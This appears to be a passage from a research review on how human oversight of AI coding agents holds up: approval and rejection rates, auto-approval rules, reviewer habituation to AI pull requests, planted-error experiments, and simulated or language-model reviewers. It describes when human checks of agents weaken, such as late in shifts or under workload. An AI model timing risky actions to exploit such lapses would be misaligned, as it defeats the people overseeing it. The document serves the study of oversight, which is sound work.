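Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic takes the lower rejection rate for single commands as a sign that many users click through permission prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but people can also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a command that lists some files. Whatever the cause, the difference shows that a modeller shouldn't estimate reliance from one kind of decision and apply it to another.

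Many commands run without an approval prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that automatically approves certain shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. In the reports of file problems, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 105 cases involving user review.

A user can therefore raise reliance to 1 for a whole class of commands with one click, and it stays there until they change the setting. A simulation in which reliance rises slightly with each approval can't represent this. These rules can also make the approval rate misleading. Suppose an agent proposes 95 routine commands and 5 doubtful ones, and the user rejects 2 of the doubtful ones. The approval rate is 98%. If the user then approves routine commands automatically, only the doubtful ones prompt for approval and the rate falls to 60%, even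 though the same commands run.

Experienced users rely on automatic approval more than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary of the same data, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, puts the share above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. It also reports that interruptions rise with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, so experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance.

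The rise may have causes other than growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may be changing the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust it from the start.

If the rise does reflect growing reliance, that reliance grows slowly. The rise was 20 percentage points over about 700 sessions, or about 0.03 points per session, while the testers' detection rate fell by 12 points within sessions. A simulation that uses the same count of approvals to drive both changes can't match both timescales.

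Users who allow automatic approval may still supervise the agent by interrupting and correcting it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and sent a correction after roughly 46% of prompts. A correction sent after the agent has finished can fix bad code but is too late to prevent a deletion.

In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share was 21% for letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for letting it use the internet or connected tools. These are the developers' own estimates, and the sample wasn't representative.

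Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, compared with 43% of other developers). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The survey can't show what causes it, but it gives modellers little reason to assume that knowing about risks lowers reliance.

An approval doesn't necessarily show trust either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. A tool that learned from those approvals to stop asking would still not ask once the person had rested.

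### Months of reviewing AI-written code

The longest record of the same people reviewing AI work comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An AI agent proposes a change, called a pull request, and a person can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025, 11,429 reviews in total.

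Each person's reviews were put in order and divided into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second.

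About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, describes the rise in approval as small and gradual.

Ordinary fatigue is an unlikely explanation because these reviewers had months of nights and weekends to recover. Yu and colleagues consider three other explanations: habituation (reviewers look less carefully after many good experiences), justified trust, and a growing backlog.

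They favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. But a comment usually records a problem or question, so a lack of comments doesn't show that nobody looked. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

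If approvals never included comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, for example, the rise in approvals alone would cut comments from 1.01 to 0.81 per review, nearly the whole observed fall. The follow-up found that the comments people did write were no shorter, no less specific and no less constructive than before, so their wording gives no sign that reviewers had become careless.

In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones in the same repositories. By June, they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often than people's. A general rise in leniency can't fully explain this change. It could reflect habituation or justified trust, because the agents received updates during 2025 and their code may have improved.

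Among reviewers who handled work from several agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin. A change in the reviewers explains this better than an improvement in one agent, although all three agents could have improved over the same months.

The longer waits suggest a backlog. They include time when nobody was looking at the code, so they don't show that people reviewed more slowly. Busier reviewers may check less, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model. That would explain the extra approvals without any lapse of attention. But Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between waiting time and approval, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

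Neither paper measures code quality, so the data can't show whether reviewers let more defects through. But the data do limit how much reliance a modeller can infer. If the code stayed the same and the entire rise in approvals came from people approving pull requests unread, the share of reviews without approval would fall in proportion to the share of pull requests that people read. The share without approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, so the share read would have fallen by about a fifth.

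## Can the parameters be measured, and have operator models been tested on people?

The GitHub reviewers approved more of the agents' code over the months, but we can't tell why from the approval rate alone. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong. The operator rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the good ones, and so approves 875. A month later, the same operator approves 905 out of 1,000. Each row of the table gives an explanation that could account for the whole rise.

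| Possible explanation | Detection rate | Good proposals rejected | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine improves, and only 60 proposals are wrong | 80% | 5% | 12 |
| The operator wants stronger evidence before rejecting | 71% | 2.7% | 29 |
| The operator accepts 24% of proposals unread | 61% | 3.8% | 39 |
| The operator gets worse at spotting wrong proposals | 50% | 5% | 50 |

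At the start, 20 wrong proposals got through. The same rise in approvals could occur whether that number fell to 12 or rose to 50, so a modeller who fits a fatigue curve to the approval log is assuming that fatigue caused the rise.

Measuring the detection and false-alarm rates would separate these rows, but it wouldn't identify the cause. An operator might accept 24% of proposals unread out of complacency, because the machine is good enough to justify doing so, or because there isn't time to read everything. All three explanations give the same two rates, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Statisticians call this an identification problem. To find the cause, someone has to change one possible cause while holding the others fixed.

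### An experiment that separates the causes

Suppose each participant reviews 100 proposals from a coding agent. The experimenters prepare the proposals in advance, so they know which are good and can keep the quality constant throughout the session. Better proposals therefore can't explain a rise in approvals.

They also plant one dangerous command per person, at either the 10th or the 80th decision, and choose the position at random before the session starts. In Anthropic's study, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach the late prompts. Random assignment avoids this problem because the early and late groups contain the same mix of people, provided that nearly everyone finishes. If careful people give up before the 80th decision, the problem returns, so the experimenters should report how many people dropped out of each group.

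If the late group catches fewer of the dangerous commands, the next step is to find out why. The experimenters can randomly give some people in the late group a break just before the test, show others a machine that makes several obvious mistakes earlier on, and remove a time limit for others. The simplest predictions are:

| Cause of the late misses | After a break | After visible machine errors | Without a time limit |
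|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Detection recovers | Little change | Some improvement |
| Complacency | Little change | Detection rises | Little change |
| Time pressure | Little change | Little change | Detection rises |

Real results would probably be harder to interpret. After a break, the mammogram readers described earlier recalled more healthy women, so a rise in detection could come from a looser criterion instead of restored ability. Seeing the machine make errors also makes errors seem more common, which can shift people's criterion without making them read more carefully. Including good proposals helps with both problems, because a looser criterion also makes people reject more of them.

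To tell whether people have stopped reading, experimenters can record which files and details they open. Eye-tracking might also help, since *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* links the two states to different eye movements in people supervising a task.

To separate complacency from justified trust, experimenters also need a standard for how much checking is enough, which they can calculate as in the earlier example of one-minute checks. They can also ask participants to estimate how often the machine is right. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, treat this judgement as a key variable, because people are more likely to accept advice they consider reliable. Skipping checks that aren't worth the time isn't complacency if the participant knows the error rate. If a participant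 thinks the machine is wrong once in a thousand cases when it is wrong once in ten, better feedback might correct that belief.

### How many people would it take?

With one planted error each, every person contributes a single result, caught or missed. To compare two groups with detection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

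The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For the 17% and 5% that Anthropic reported,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.1411 + 0.0475) / 0.0144 ≈ 103,

or 206 people in total. More cautious versions of the formula give between 106 and 122 per group.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. A fall half as large, from 17% to 11%, would take about 520 people per group. Testing whether two causes interact also takes many people. Suppose a break raises detection from 5% to 17% when the machine has been reliable, but has no effect when the machine has made visible errors, because those people already catch 17%. Showing that the break's effect depends on the machine's record would take about 257 people in each of four groups, or just over 1,000 in all, which is about the size of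 Anthropic's study.

Measuring the shape of the decline is harder still. If detection falls from 17% to 5% over 50 decisions, a straight line puts it at 11% after 25 decisions, while exponential decay puts it at 9.2%. Telling these values apart would take about 2,300 people, all tested at the 25th decision, even if the rates at both ends were known exactly. Modellers will therefore usually have to guess which curve is right, although in this example the choice changes the detection rate by less than two percentage points.

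Planting several errors per person saves money, but one person's results tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.3 (an invented value), four errors per person give about as much information as 2.1 independent ones, so each group needs 49 people instead of 103. The drawback is that someone who finds two planted errors in an hour will start looking for more.

A company with ten reviewers would need about 21 planted errors per reviewer, split between the start and the end of shifts. It could plant one a week for each reviewer over roughly five months. Testing every reviewer at both times would also cancel out most of the differences between reviewers. But the machine and the reviewers' trust in it may change over five months, so the tests should alternate between the start and the end of shifts throughout.

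The good proposals provide much more data. Suppose people reject 1% of them early in the session and the detection rate is 17%, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.37. If detection then falls to 5% because only the criterion moves, the false-alarm rate should drop to about 0.13%. A late group of 103 people who each judge 50 good proposals would reject about 7 of them in total. If sensitivity fell instead and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, the group would reject about 52. Researchers could probably use this difference to tell the two explanations apart, which they couldn't do with only one planted error per person.

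### A radar operator with twelve seconds per case

The clearest published comparison between a simulated reviewer and real ones concerns time pressure. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) had people classify moving objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. Participants clicked on an object to see details such as its speed and altitude, then used a decision tree to classify it. Following the tree correctly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others.

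Each two-minute round contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, a number Kaza and colleagues call the task load. Task load measures how much work arrives in a fixed time, unlike the running count of decisions in Turan's model.

Their simulated operator takes 12 seconds per object, the middle of the range they had seen in preliminary trials, and never makes a mistake in following the tree. In two minutes it therefore finishes ten objects. A coin toss decides the rest. That gives the following predictions:

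| Objects in the round | Objects finished | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 87% | 5% |
| 9 | 9 | 87% | 5% |
| 12 | 10 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 10 | 75% | 20% |

Kaza and colleagues predicted the detection rates before the experiment, and the measured rates were within 10 percentage points of their predictions, which is encouraging for a model with a single timing parameter. But the predicted fall in detection is only 12 points, so an error of 10 points would be almost as large as the effect. A model that always predicted 81%, regardless of the number of objects, would be within about six points of the predictions in the table.

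Part of the agreement also comes from the experiment's design, because when people ran out of time, its program classified the remaining objects at random, as the model did. In an approval queue, unread proposals might instead go through by default. With 15 objects, the same operator would then catch only 58% of hostile ones and wrongly flag 3% of the others. False alarms would fall under pressure instead of quadrupling, so the rule for unread cases matters as much as the operator's speed.

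The comparison also leaves out the slowest participants, because Kaza and colleagues kept only the 18 of 28 people who completed at least 55% of the objects. According to the model, that would exclude anyone who needed more than about 21 seconds per object. The researchers also encouraged people to rest between rounds to keep fatigue from affecting the results, so the experiment can't support a fatigue curve. It does lend some support to rules like Naito's, in which detection falls because the work exceeds the available time.

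A second experiment, with usable data from 14 participants, compared two ways of choosing which objects from a batch of 30 to send to the person. One sent seven at random. The other estimated how much a human decision on each object would reduce the expected loss from errors, and sent the objects with the largest reductions. The second method produced clearly lower losses. This shows the value of choosing which cases to send, but it is a weak test of the task-load curve because the second method rarely sent more than nine objects, a load at which the simulated operator still finishes everything.

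Their method needs only the operator's detection rate and false-alarm rate, measured at each task load, so it doesn't depend on a theory of the operator's mind. Instead of a fatigue formula, an approval simulation could use a similar table of rates measured at different points in a shift.

### Predicting complacency with a robotic arm

NASA funded models of astronauts operating a robotic arm with varying amounts of automation. *Using Modeling and Simulation to Predict Operator Performance and Automation-Induced Complacency* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2015) presents one of these models as a case study with an empirical validation. For an earlier conference paper, *Validating a Model of Automation Supporting the Robotic Arm Controller* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013), the team ran the same simulated arm task with human operators and with a computer model of the operator. The model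 predicts where the operator looks and, from that, how the operator responds when the automation fails. The team reported that the human data supported these predictions.

*MIDAS-FAST*, a project poster by Sebok, Wickens and colleagues, appears to cover the same work. It reports a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and observed probability of detecting an automation failure, the most relevant quantity for an approval simulation.

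The correlation is less conclusive than it looks, because the poster doesn't give the number of conditions compared. With only three conditions, two unrelated sets of numbers would correlate at least this strongly, positively or negatively, about 16% of the time. A correlation also doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low overall. If a model predicted detection rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and people achieved 45%, 40% and 35%, the correlation would be perfect even though people missed far more failures than predicted. Such a model could help a designer choose between displays, but it would badly understate the danger of each one.

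The poster summarises the project's main idea with the "lumberjack analogy", that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation helps while it works but leads to worse performance when it fails. A simulation of an approval queue could make the detection rate depend on how much of the job the machine does, as well as on how often the machine is right.

### When the test data also shape the model

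Many of the same researchers built S-PRINT, a tool that predicts how a tired astronaut copes when automation fails unexpectedly. It is one of the few models to combine fatigue with reliance on automation. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent explain in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses* that the fatigue settings draw on a review of sleep experiments. For example, the model sets performance at 35% below normal when someone has just woken up, with half of that loss recovered after 15 minutes and all of it after 30. These numbers have a source that others can check, unlike the floor in Turan's simulation.

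The penalty for an automation failure has weaker support. The tool scores how much the automation does, how reliable it normally is, and whether anything signals the failure. It adds the scores with equal weights and slows the simulated astronaut accordingly. Earlier research suggests that each factor matters, but doesn't show that they matter equally or that their effects can simply be added together.

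Sebok and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people operated a simulated robotic arm and an automated life-support system that unexpectedly failed. They compared the model's predictions with people's completion times, errors and workload, but their summary gives no figures for the match. They report that the study let them improve the model's predictions. This is reasonable, but the same data can no longer test the model independently. Their account of the experiment doesn't mention tired participants, so it provides no evidence that the fatigue and automation penalties work together as assumed.

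### Models of trust and workload

*Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019) reviews operator models for Australia's defence science agency. One kind it covers, system dynamics models, treats quantities such as trust as levels that change continuously. In one such model, where an operator supervises three unmanned vehicles, trust moves gradually towards the capability the operator perceives, much as in Gao and Lee's rule. A constant called the trust change time sets how fast trust moves, and trust affects how often the operator overrides the machine. Modellers can estimate the starting trust and the trust change time by fitting the model to simulator trials.

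The model also includes the time the operator takes to notice that the machine's performance has changed. This delay can be hard to distinguish from the delay in adjusting trust. In a simplified version where one delay follows the other, an operator who takes 2 minutes to notice and 10 to adjust their trust behaves exactly like one who takes 10 to notice and 2 to adjust. Researchers can't tell these operators apart from a record of overrides, even though the first could use a reason to trust the machine and the second could use a clearer display. Asking people during the trial what they had noticed would show which delay was longer.

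In the other kind of model, discrete-event simulation, tasks wait in a queue for the operator. Being too busy or too idle makes the operator slower to notice when a vehicle needs attention. In one such model, two operators share a queue and can correct each other's errors. Wang and Kosowski report that this model reproduced the results of an experiment on teams. Helping each other was useful when the work was unevenly divided, but unnecessary when it was evenly divided and fairly predictable.

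Wang and Kosowski also rebuilt two of the system-dynamics models and got similar outputs from the same inputs. This shows that the published descriptions are complete enough to reproduce the models, but it isn't a new test on people. These models assume that an operator's interventions improve performance, so they will get the direction of the effect wrong if a tired operator overrides good decisions.

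Rowan's dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (2023), tested models of mental workload in three experiments with 40 people each. The participants handled several tasks at once, and Rowan compared the models with the participants' own ratings and with objective measures. Workload remained higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. A model that calculates workload only from what the person is doing at the moment would miss this.

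The same effect could matter for a programmer who repeatedly switches between writing code and approving an agent's commands. A simulation could include it by adding a temporary penalty for each interruption, so that 20 approvals scattered through the day would be more tiring than 20 in a row. But Rowan's models predict workload, and converting workload into a detection rate would take another experiment.

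### Language models as stand-ins for reviewers

Using a language model to simulate reviewers avoids the expense of recruiting hundreds of people. Turan did this with the three personas mentioned earlier, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on strict compliance. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52.

The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well with each other (0.71), but less well with the pragmatic one (0.42 and 0.47). The cautious persona considered 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic persona 87. This is roughly what anyone would expect from the personas' names, and different instructions would presumably have produced a different amount of disagreement. The overall figure of 0.52 therefore depends partly on how Turan described the personas, and it can't be used to predict how much three real reviewers would disagree.

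The personas' majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time. Giving every action the most common label, "needs approval", would have matched 42%, so the personas' labels clearly reflected something about risk. But Turan's labels are one person's careful judgements, and matching them doesn't show whether someone would catch a risky action on a busy afternoon.

Turan doesn't use the personas to simulate fatigue, and they would be poorly suited to it. A language model that judges each action in a separate request has no memory of earlier ones, so earlier reviews can't affect its later answers. Telling it that it has already reviewed 300 actions might make it approve more, but that would reflect what it has learned about how people describe tiredness. Researchers would still need data from tired people to check whether the model behaves like them.

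Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, simulate part of the human role in an economy of 50 to 1,000 AI agents. People act as adjudicators who can penalise the owners of misbehaving agents. The simulated adjudicator seems to use fixed rules, with thresholds based on 30 labelled scenarios, rather than a language model's judgement. They promise to check it against three human evaluators on 50 alerts and to publish the results in a companion paper. It isn't clear whether they have done so.

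Even if the simulated adjudicator agreed with the evaluators on 45 of the 50 alerts, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Using three evaluators is a good idea because it shows how often people agree with each other, and the simulated adjudicator can hardly be expected to do better. But 50 alerts are too few to show how a person's judgement changes over a long shift.

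Agreement can also be misleadingly high when nearly every proposal is good. If a person and a language model each approve 97% of proposals at random, they will agree 94% of the time without reading any. A better test would give both the same mix of good proposals and planted errors, then compare their detection rates, their false-alarm rates and which errors they miss. The last comparison matters most if a language model also writes the proposals, because the model standing in for the person may miss the same errors as the model it is reviewing.

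### What should a simulation report disclose?

Modellers should state whether they measured each number describing the operator, took it from a particular experiment, fitted it to data or simply chose it. Citing "psychological research" is too vague, as the sources for the sigmoid curve showed. The table lists where the numbers in Turan's simulation came from.

| Setting | Value | Source | Other values tried |
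|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate when fresh | 100% | Assumed | None |
| Reviews before the decline | 25 | Assumed | 10 and 50 |
| Loss per further review | 2 points | Assumed | None |
| Lowest detection rate | 20% | Assumed | None |
| Recovery during the run | None | Left out | None |
| Share of dangerous actions | 66% | Turan's labels | None |
| Order of the actions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

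Turan acknowledges most of these assumptions, and that all the results come from the same 125 actions. But the table shows that the floor, which largely determines whether reviewing everything is harmful, has only one value.

A report should give a fresh operator's accuracy as a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. It should also include the proportion of proposals that were wrong in the test that produced those rates, so that readers can allow for the low-prevalence effect. If wrong proposals are rarer on the job than in the test, the modeller should also try lower detection rates.

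The report should also clearly describe the order of cases. A modeller can shuffle the queue many times and report the spread of results, then add the worst plausible order, such as one where an attacker waits until the end of a shift. If the agent's proposals arrive in a natural order, the report should include that order too.

When the modeller has compared the simulated operator with real people, the report should say which data the modeller used to set the parameters and which to test them. It should also give the number of people excluded and the size of the errors in each condition, along with any correlation. If a language model plays the reviewer, readers need its exact version, its instructions and the results of repeated runs. Turan found small differences between runs of the risk-scoring model even at the setting meant to make its answers most repeatable.

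Finally, the modeller should run the simulation with no fatigue and with extreme fatigue to confirm that the results differ. When Sebok and colleagues gave the S-PRINT tool to ten trial users at NASA, one got identical results for very different levels of fatigue. The tool had two similar menus, one for creating a sleep history and one for applying it, and users could easily pick the wrong one.
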